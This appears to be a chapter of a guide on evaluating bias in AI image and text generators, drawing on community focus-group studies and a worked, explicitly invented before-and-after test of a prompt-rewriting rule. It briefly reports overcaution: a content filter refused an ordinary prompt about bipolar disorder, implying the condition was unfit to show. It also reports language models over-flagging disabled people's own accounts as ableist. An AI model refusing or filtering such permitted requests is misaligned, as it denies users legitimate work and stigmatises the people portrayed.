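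2. Discuss standards. In 90-minute focus groups, each about one country, participants described good and bad portrayals they had seen in the media.
3. Collect prompts. Participants suggested prompts in a survey, and the researchers edited them into a set of 120. They reworded "A day in Lahore", for example, because a model might draw daylight instead of the city.
4. Generate pictures. The researchers assigned each prompt at random to two of four image models and kept the first two pictures from each.
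5. Judge the pictures. In a second focus group, participants each reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts. They noted what the models got right and wrong, then discussed it.
6. Analyse the comments. The researchers transcribed the discussions, gave similar comments the same label and grouped the labels into themes.

This process can identify kinds of failure but not how common they are. The 36 participants could review at most 180 sets of pictures, so if the researchers used all 120 prompts, most prompts had only one or two reviewers. The researchers also controlled which pictures people saw, which is why they call the study "community-centered" rather than participatory.

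In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) had 21 people with various disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs write and edit their own prompts. This gives participants more control and is closer to everyday use, but when everyone sees different pictures, it is harder to tell whether two people disagree or got different results.

### What South Asian participants noticed

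Some pictures did not show their subject. "Heer Ranjha" is a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, but the models drew only a man, and a Pakistani participant thought he looked like a northern Indian monarch. The picture would have passed a test that checked only the man's race.

Other pictures used Indian culture to represent all of South Asia. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" looked Indian. A prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours Bengali, produced Hindi text. FairFace, which the DoFaiR benchmark uses, has no separate categories for Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis, so it could not have detected this problem. A rule that adds "South Asian" to a prompt for a family might therefore improve the racial count even if the pictures show only one country's clothes.

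Participants also found stereotypes of groups within countries. A Dalit academic said that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or celebrations. When prompted for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the models produced images of upper-caste customs.

Many tropes were plausible in a single picture. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", a Pakistani participant got pictures of a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Peshawar has dusty streets, but it also has markets, frescos and old woodwork, which the pictures left out. Participants accepted headscarves in pictures of Eid, but objected when every picture of Muslim women included them.

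All of the participants spoke English and 17 were academic researchers, so Qadri and colleagues warn that the group may mostly reflect the views of wealthier city-dwellers.

### Seventeen stereotypes of disability

The best-known study of this kind on disability, *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. According to CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington, the team included four Google researchers, three of whom had worked on the South Asian study. *Understanding bias in text-to-image AI models*, an outside summary, lists the models as Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the participants' conditions as sensory, mobility and mental health disabilities or chronic illnesses.

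Participants identified 17 stereotypes. Some, such as the constant use of wheelchairs, become clear only across many pictures, and Lichtenberg and colleagues found that one still common in 2026. A follow-up study, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, sorted those that can appear in a single picture into four groups:

| Group | What the picture shows |
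|---|---|
| Pity | A person who looks sad or in pain |
| The extraordinary | Bionic, superhero or exaggerated imagery |
| Medicine and death | A medical setting, or a scene that suggests an afterlife |
| Faulty assistive technology | A device drawn or used wrongly, or shown instead of the person |

The list includes pity and superheroes as separate problems, so replacing one with the other would not count as an improvement. Participants wanted to see disabled people doing ordinary things, such as cooking or looking after children.

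The outside summary gives examples of problems that counting wheelchairs would miss. For "blind parents with children", a model put sunglasses on the whole family, as if the children must be blind too. Prompts about mental health produced faceless or decaying figures, like those in a horror film. A content filter rejected another prompt, for bipolar disorder, so it produced no image. This may have prevented a frightening picture, but rejecting the prompt also implied that the condition was unfit to show.

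Participants disliked having to experiment with prompts to get varied results. They suggested that generators show several different pictures for each prompt and display the prompt alongside them. A visible prompt could identify a condition with no outward sign, such as chronic pain, so the picture wouldn't need a symbol for it.

### How disabled people judged text

Gadiraju and colleagues used a similar method for text in 2023. In 19 focus groups, 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot based on Google's language model LaMDA and discussed its answers. According to the summary of the study in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), participants found the answers subtly offensive and reductive. The chatbot usually described disabled people as wheelchair users, as inspiring, or as sad and in need of help. A filter for toxic language would probably miss most of these answers.

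Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, measured this gap between people and software. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people, three toxicity classifiers and four language models rate 200 comments collected from social media. Of these comments, 175 were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. Most of the ableist comments were implicit, a category that included patronising praise such as calling someone brave for living with a disability.

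Disabled people rated the ableist comments 7.07 out of 10 for toxicity on average, while the classifiers' average was 2.46. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because at least one of the classifiers, Perspective, estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. But GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, which used the same ten-point scale as the disabled people, also rated the comments significantly less toxic than they did.

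When GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated comments for ableism instead of toxicity, they often made the opposite mistake and gave higher ratings than disabled people did, especially for the 25 comments that weren't ableist. Some of those came from people describing their own lives, such as someone who couldn't wear a mask because of a heart condition. Filtering training data with a toxicity classifier might therefore keep the patronising praise, while filtering it with a language model's ableism ratings might delete what disabled people say about themselves.

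Another 40 disabled people judged the language models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They appreciated the short, clear descriptions of common insults but found many explanations generic, clinical and judgmental. A model trained to recognise ableism may still discuss disability disrespectfully.

Even this study averaged only six or seven judges per comment, with 1,300 toxicity ratings for 200 comments. About a quarter of the disabled participants were autistic, so if the researchers assigned comments at random, a comment about autism might have had only one or two autistic raters.

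### A before-and-after test of the users

In their 2026 experiment, Mack and colleagues tried to change how users choose pictures instead of changing the model. They showed each of 103 people, 35 of them disabled, ten pictures from DALL·E 3, eight of which contained a stereotype. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each picture in a presentation about disability.

The researchers then assigned them at random to one of four conditions: a one-page guide to the four groups of stereotypes, comments on each picture from the language model GPT-4o mini, both, or neither. Everyone rated the same pictures again.

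People who read the guide lowered their ratings of the stereotyped pictures by about 0.6 points, significantly more than people who did not. The guide had no significant effect on ratings of the other pictures. Random assignment makes it very likely that the guide caused the difference. The guide also made people less confident in their judgement, perhaps because they now knew how much they had missed.

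The language model's comments had no significant effect overall. The model failed to flag 17 of the study's 40 stereotyped pictures and wrongly flagged 2 of the 10 that had no stereotype. Participants changed their ratings to match these errors more than half the time. Showing human judges an AI model's assessment can therefore make their answers less independent.

The experiment doesn't show whether DALL·E 3's own mitigations improved its pictures, because all participants saw pictures from the same version. Disabled participants tended to rate the stereotyped pictures lower than non-disabled participants did, before and after, but there were too few disabled participants for a statistical comparison. An evaluator who combined the two groups' ratings might therefore overestimate how acceptable the pictures are to the people they portray.

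### Should a disability be visible?

Many participants in the 2026 experiment wanted the person in the picture to "look disabled". A wheelchair was enough for one non-disabled participant to decide. Among the pictures without stereotypes, the lowest-rated showed a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, and several participants complained that the person didn't look disabled enough. Most people with bipolar disorder look like any other shopper, so these participants were asking for a stereotype.

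Disabled people sometimes wanted visible signs of disability too. One participant with chronic fatigue liked a picture of a tired woman at the post office because ordinary errands can feel impossible some days. An interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a picture of a peaceful-looking person and kept generating new ones until one showed the anger and stress she felt. The language model generated a warning that the new picture invited pity, but she disagreed.

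People with physical disabilities also differ over how to present themselves. *How do people with physical disabilities want to construct virtual identities* analysed their views on avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual worlds. Leaving an impairment behind was the most central topic, but displaying it was also among the six core topics, as was freedom of choice. Users can change their own avatars at will, but people shown in a generated picture have no such control, and the picture may influence how viewers see others with the same disability.

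### Choosing whom to ask

The right number of participants depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose one in ten members of a group would notice a particular problem in a picture. If 25 randomly chosen members look at it, the chance that none of them notices the problem is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. With eight members, it is 43%. A small panel can therefore find common problems, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many people would object to them. If 10 of the 25 object to a picture, the share of the whole group who would object could be from about 23% to 59%. That range assumes a random sample, which real panels rarely are.

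Evaluators can recruit individuals or work through organisations. An organisation may have knowledge and contacts that individuals lack, but its interests can differ from those of the people it represents. In Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*, disability groups describe assembling pictures of businesspeople, farmers and athletes to replace images of beggars. One of the groups, Ottobock, makes prostheses and knows many people with limb differences, but someone who prefers not to wear a prosthesis might choose different pictures. A collection of only successful people could also create a new stereotype, so an evaluator should ask people outside the organisation to check it.

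Pay affects who can take part. Qadri and colleagues gave each participant the local equivalent of $300 for two focus groups and a survey. Mack and colleagues paid $10 for a 30-minute experiment and $30 for a 90-minute interview. Much other testing is unpaid. A TikTok user publicised Midjourney's tendency to draw autistic people as white men, and the blog post *disability and dalle* reported no visibly disabled people in the results of more than 800 DALL·E prompts, though not all of them were for people. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues argue that AI developers should respect disabled people's labour in this kind of work. Paying people only after they find a fault would leave their unsuccessful searches unpaid.

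*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) avoids recruitment by comparing language models' portrayals of disabled people with disabled people's descriptions of themselves on Reddit. This takes less of their time and shows how they write when no researcher is asking. But disabled Reddit users are not typical of all disabled people, and they have no chance to judge the models' portrayals.

Entry requirements can exclude the people a test is about. The 2026 experiment included pictures of blind people, some wearing blindfolds, but participants had to be able to view images comfortably, and only one was blind or visually impaired. Blind people could judge a detailed description of a picture, although whoever wrote it would decide which details to include.

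A person with several marginalised identities may notice what separate panels for each identity miss. In *Rethinking digital and AI inclusion*, a visually impaired advocate of Indian background helped create pictures of herself with an image generator. The prompt included "woman", "Asian" and "blind" but gave no age, and the generator drew an elderly woman. She knew at once that the picture was wrong, whereas a panel judging an imaginary blind woman might have accepted it. Evaluators can look for people they have missed by asking each participant who else should see the pictures, and can reserve part of the budget to recruit them.

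### When participants disagree

An average rating can hide disagreement among the people portrayed. Suppose 20 disabled people rate a generator's pictures of disabled teachers from 1 to 7, and all give them a 4. The developer then removes most of the wheelchairs and canes. Ten people now give the pictures a 7 because the teachers look like ordinary staff, and ten give them a 1 because disability has disappeared. The average is still 4, so the mitigation seems to have had no effect. Reporting that ten people preferred each version, and why, would show how it divided them.

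Evaluators don't need a vote to settle every disagreement. Some are about facts, and one person who reads both Hindi and Bengali can tell which appears in a picture. When opinions differ between subgroups, the evaluator should report each subgroup separately, as *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures* did for people with depression and young people. A vote among the 13 participants who knew India could have hidden the Dalit academic's objection, although she knew the most about the lives in those pictures.

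The 2024 focus groups suggested that a generator could offer several different pictures when people disagree about what they prefer, as they do about visible disability. But the user who chooses may not belong to the group portrayed. If non-disabled users keep choosing the wheelchair because it is easy to recognise, their choices will bring back the stereotype. A developer can reduce this risk by varying the default set, so that one picture shows a teacher with a cane and another a teacher with no visible disability. The set would leave out clear errors such as blindfolds, and a user with PTSD could still ask for an angry face.

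## Running a before-and-after test of a mitigation

People can judge whether a mitigation improved a portrayal only if someone has produced outputs with and without it. A developer can do this before release and combine the earlier tests into one procedure:

1. State the target and a pass mark.
2. Write prompts where diversity is wanted, where it is wrong and where identity is irrelevant.
3. Run every prompt with the mitigation on and off.
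4. Measure counts, facts, surroundings and tropes.
5. Search for effects that nobody listed.
6. Have people from the affected groups review samples.
7. Decide what to do with the mitigation.

This example and its results are invented. A company that provides pictures for schools notices that its image generator mostly draws workers as men, so it adds a rule that rewrites prompts. If a prompt mentions people but gives no gender or race, the rule adds one of two genders and one of four descents, each chosen with equal odds. "A firefighter" might become "an Asian woman firefighter". To protect history lessons, the rule skips any prompt that contains a year.

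### The target and the pass mark

The company wants half the workers to be women and decides in advance to accept 45% to 55%. To limit side effects, it also requires that no trope become ten percentage points more common within any group.

Other companies could reasonably choose other numbers. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system that serves many contexts, but that one can specify the process its providers and deployers should follow. Writing down the target before the test is part of such a process, because it stops the company from choosing a target to fit the results.

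To pass, the whole margin of error must fall inside the passing range, not just the estimate. If 51% of 400 pictures show women, the margin of error is 4.9 points, so the true share could be almost 56%, which is outside the range. With 1,000 pictures, the margin is 3.1 points, and the whole interval from 48% to 54% is inside the range.

### Prompts and the control condition

| Prompts | Examples | What the rule should do |
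|---|---|---|
| Diversity wanted | "a firefighter", "a chef", "a line cook" | Vary the people |
| Diversity wrong | "delegates to the constitutional convention of 1787", "the signers of the Declaration of Independence" | Add nothing |
| Identity irrelevant | "an empty classroom", "a volcano in cross-section" | Add nothing, and put no people in the picture |

The list includes both a chef and a line cook because comparing them can reveal a link between identity and status. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes a small test in which ChatGPT drew the chef as a white man of about 50 posing in formal whites, and the line cook as a young Asian man bent over a plate.

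Some prompts should also ask for a historically inaccurate picture, such as a Black woman at the 1787 convention. OpenAI expects its image model to follow such requests, so a picture of a white man would count as an error here.

For the control condition, the company runs the same prompts on the same model version and settings, but with the rule off. The people who label the pictures don't know which condition each came from. The company also runs the control twice with different seeds and compares the two sets. Any differences its software finds between them come from chance or faulty measurement, since the rule was off both times.

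For DALL·E 3, OpenAI published portraits of veterinarians from before and after it tuned its instructions for rewriting prompts. But its scores rated only the edits to the prompts, so a rewriter could score well even if the words it added made every woman look like a model in an advertisement.

### How many outputs to collect

The trope in this example is a worker who poses beside the equipment instead of using it. The company wants to be able to detect a rise from 30% to 40%. For two separate samples of equal size, the number of outputs needed in each condition is:

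n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the rule had no effect, the test would still show one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. The required sample is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 outputs per condition. Detecting a rise from 30% to only 35% would take about 1,370.

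Those outputs should come from many prompts, because the company would learn nothing about how the model depicts nurses from 353 pictures of firefighters.

Using the same seeds with the rule on and off can reduce the number of pictures needed, because each picture then has a partner, as in the paired image test. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed. Suppose that in 200 pairs, 30 show the trope only with the rule on and 14 only with it off. If the rule had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Treating the same pictures as two separate samples could miss the effect, because with overall rates of 38% with the rule on and 30% with it off, that probability would be about 9%.

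### Reading the results

The company obtains these invented results:

| Measure | Rule off | Rule on |
|---|---|---|
| Women among workers | 25% | 50% |
| Worker poses instead of working | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong race or sex, historical prompt with a year | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Wrong race or sex, historical prompt without a year | 2 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Background flagged as run-down | 14% | 18.5% |
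| Person added to an empty scene | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The company needs to check the rise in posing separately for men and women before concluding that it is a new stereotype. Suppose women pose in 60% of their pictures and men in 20%, whether the rule is on or off. If the rule raises the share of women among the workers from a quarter to half, the overall rate of posing rises from 30% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%) to 40% (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%). The rule has doubled both the number of women shown posing and the number shown working, without changing how the model portrays women.

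The evidence that women's portrayal stayed the same is still weak. Only about 88 of the 353 pictures made with the rule off show women, compared with about 176 with it on. The margin of error for the difference is therefore 12.5 points, so a ten-point rise could go undetected. To get 353 pictures of women in each condition, the company would need to make about 1,412 pictures with the rule off and 706 with it on. If 60% of the women in each set are still posing, the margin shrinks to about seven points, and the company can conclude that the rule stayed within its limit.

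A test that finds no errors in 100 outputs is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, because a 3% rate would give no errors with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, a service that drew 10,000 such pictures a day would produce about 300 wrong ones. In general, finding no errors in n outputs is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n, so supporting a claim of less than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 outputs without any.

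The zero-error result also applies only to prompts like those tested. Prompts without a year produced 88 errors, about as many as expected, because the rule adds "white" and "man" together only one time in eight. A historical-events benchmark such as DoFaiR would reveal this failure if its prompts omitted the dates.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

Software flagged run-down backgrounds in 14% of the pictures made with the rule off. To learn how often it is right, people label a random sample that includes pictures it did not flag. They find that the software catches 90% of run-down backgrounds, its sensitivity, and correctly passes 95% of the others, its specificity. The estimated true rate is:

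True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09/0.85, or about 10.6%. In 1,000 pictures, the software would flag about 95 of the 106 run-down backgrounds and wrongly flag 45 of the other 894.

The correction is uncertain. If the specificity comes from 200 hand-labelled pictures, it could be from about 92% to 98%, which puts the true rate between 7% and 14%.

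The company must repeat the check with the rule on, because changing the people in the images can change the detector's errors. Suppose the detector is more likely to call a street run-down when a Black person is standing in it, and its specificity falls to 90%. The 18.5% it flagged then corresponds to (0.185 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 10.6%, the same as before the rule, so the backgrounds have not become poorer. Without the repeated check, the company would have wrongly concluded that its rule made them poorer.

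### Many measures and unexpected effects

A full test might compare 20 measures. If the rule affected none of them and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each measure is tested at the 0.25% level. Detecting the rise from 30% to 40% then takes about 670 outputs per condition instead of 353.

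Published results aren't always corrected for multiple comparisons. In its September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI compared two new models with the previous one on blocking prohibited content. It marked 12 of 60 differences as significant and noted that it had not made this correction. Chance alone would produce about three, so most of the 12 are probably real, but a reader can't tell which.

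Open-ended searches involve far more comparisons. Suppose the company's object detector can detect 300 kinds of object, and 22 of them appear at significantly different rates in the two conditions. About 15 would do so by chance. Two of the 22 look like stereotypes. With the rule on, more workers hold clipboards (13%, compared with 6%), and more have a toddler nearby.

The company can't confirm these findings with the pictures that suggested them. It chose the objects because they differed in that sample, so a difference that arose by chance would show up again in a retest on the same pictures. It writes down that it will check only clipboards and toddlers, then generates a new set of pictures from new prompts and seeds. The difference in toddlers turns out to be chance. Clipboards appear in 11% of the new pictures with the rule on and 6% with it off. That difference is real, though smaller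 than the first estimate, which is common when a tester picks out the largest differences. A company that can't do a second run can set aside half of its outputs at the start and not look at them until it has chosen which objects to test.

Women who work in the jobs shown then review a random sample of pictures from both conditions, without being told which condition each picture came from. They see both flagged and unflagged pictures, and answer the evaluator's questions about role, aims and variety. One firefighter might notice that the women's uniforms are always spotless, even at a fire. The company would then count clean uniforms in a fresh sample, as with the clipboards.

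### What outsiders can do

Outsiders usually can't switch off a company's mitigation. They can compare dated versions of the model from before and after the company announced a change, but other parts of the model may have changed too. Prompts that the mitigation shouldn't affect help show whether they did. If pictures of firefighters change sharply and pictures of volcanoes don't, a general update to the image model is a less likely explanation. Companies retire old versions, so it helps to run the same prompts every month and save the results.

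Some interfaces return the rewritten prompt with the picture, so a tester can send "a firefighter" 1,000 times and count the words the system added. This is direct evidence of how the system rewrites prompts. Running the original and rewritten prompts through an open model with matching seeds shows how the added words change the picture, though only in that model. Neither test works with a generator that never writes out a second prompt.

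With an open model, an outsider has complete control of the test and can write a rule like the invented one, run the model with and without it, and publish the code. However, the result applies to that rule and model and may not apply to a commercial product.

The Mind the Product test instead added an instruction to ChatGPT's prompts. In April 2026, its author used a fresh account with memory off to request one picture for each of 11 jobs, then repeated the requests with an instruction to avoid stereotypes about gender, race, age and background. The first set showed seven men and four women, and nine of the 11 were white. In the second set, nearly everyone was a woman, and nine of the 11 had the same short dark hair.

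The person's age changed by less than a decade in ten of the 11 pairs, so the doctor and the chief executive were still older than the flight attendant. The Latino janitor became a Latina woman doing the same work, and the wet-floor sign in the picture changed from Spanish and English to English only. Mind the Product concludes that the instruction replaced one default person with another.

That may be right, but the sample is tiny. If we treat the pictures as a random sample, nine out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 98%. The article also contradicts itself, reporting a woman in all 11 pictures but describing the second line cook as an Asian man. Any mitigations OpenAI uses were presumably active in both rounds, so the comparison tests only the added instruction. The test would be easy to repeat with 50 pictures per job and labellers who don't know which round each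 picture came from.

### What laboratories publish

OpenAI's 2025 addendum on GPT-4o image generation has the most detailed bias figures of the recent OpenAI and Google image system cards discussed here. Besides overall shares by gender, race and skin tone, it reports how often a set of 20 pictures from one prompt included more than one group, such as both men and women. It also reports Shannon entropy, a measure of balance that is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common.

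| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that produced both men and women | 35% | 46% |
| Gender balance (entropy) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Racial balance (entropy) | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The share of mixed prompts is an easy test to pass, because a set of 20 doctors counts as mixed if it includes one woman. A generator that drew women 5% of the time would still produce a mixed set for 64% of prompts.

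With GPT-4o, 21% of the people were women, but 54% of prompts produced 20 pictures of a single gender. If every picture had a 21% chance of showing a woman, regardless of the prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts would do that. The women must have been concentrated in certain prompts, but readers can't tell which ones because OpenAI did not publish results by prompt.

The addendum includes a test for unwanted diversity, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". The people in the images matched the expected identity 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI wrote that its figures don't imply a single correct balance, but it treats more mixed results as better and planned to use the figures to measure progress. The addendum gives no pass mark, and its comparison between two different models can't show what any mitigation did. It also doesn't measure clothing, surroundings or tropes.

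OpenAI's newer image cards have no figures on who appears in the generated pictures. Google published such figures for Imagen 3 in 2024, but three of its later cards, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), have none. They report which competing models' pictures people prefer on tasks such as editing and infographics, and list the kinds of harmful content that Google tries to prevent. All three recommend the models for historically accurate scenes, but none reports how often the models depict the people in those scenes accurately. The companies may still run these tests internally.

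For text models, the published measures cover different questions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias evaluation, "first-person fairness", which tests whether a chatbot treats users differently according to their apparent gender or race. A model could treat all users alike and still write the same stereotyped character for each of them, such as a resilient Black woman.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the standard by which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias. One of Anthropic's system cards also lists a test of election integrity and the multiple-choice test BBQ. These measures are useful for their own purposes, but they don't test how a mitigation changes the characters in a story.

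### What the developer can decide

The school picture service could reasonably keep the rule for pictures of workers. The rule met the target for women, and women's rate of posing stayed within the limit. The clipboards are a minor drawback, and the company can work on the posing separately, since it was there before the rule. But keeping the rule unchanged would also keep the 88 errors in 100 historical pictures.

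Narrowing the mitigation by context would address those errors. Instead of checking whether a prompt mentions a year, the company could use a language model to decide whether the people in the prompt have a known identity. This keeps the benefit for prompts about workers and requires nothing from the user. But the new check will also make mistakes, and they may be hard to notice. For example, if it treats "a nurse in a field hospital" as historical, the generator will go back to its old default for that prompt.

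Showing users the rewritten prompt makes such mistakes visible. The service could display "We added: Asian, woman" above the picture, with a button to remove the words. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases and conflict with what users want, and planned to help users customise it. Users who see the rewrite can correct all three problems, and the company can learn where its rule annoys people. Displaying the rewrite takes little extra work when the system already writes a second prompt. But a pupil who doesn't know what the signers looked like won't know that the added words are wrong, and many users won't read them.

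Asking the user first is better when the prompt is ambiguous and a wrong guess would cause problems, as in a textbook. For example, it would be useful to ask whether the user wants the historical signers or a modern re-enactment. Asking what race a firefighter should be would be tiresome on every request, and some people would find it offensive. The service could ask only when its check is inconclusive, or let teachers save a preference. In 2025 OpenAI pointed to personalization settings and explicit prompts as ways for users to control the people in their pictures. Settings spare users repeated questions, but the company still has to choose a good default.

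Withdrawing the rule makes sense if the errors are serious and the company can't fix them quickly. The company should compare the rule with the control condition, which is what would replace it, rather than with a perfect generator. Here, withdrawing the rule would cut the historical errors from 88 to 2 in 100, but women would go back to being a quarter of the workers. The company could instead limit the rule to a short list of present-day jobs while it builds a better check. That would be a new mitigation and would need its own test, with prompts the developers had not seen while writing the check.
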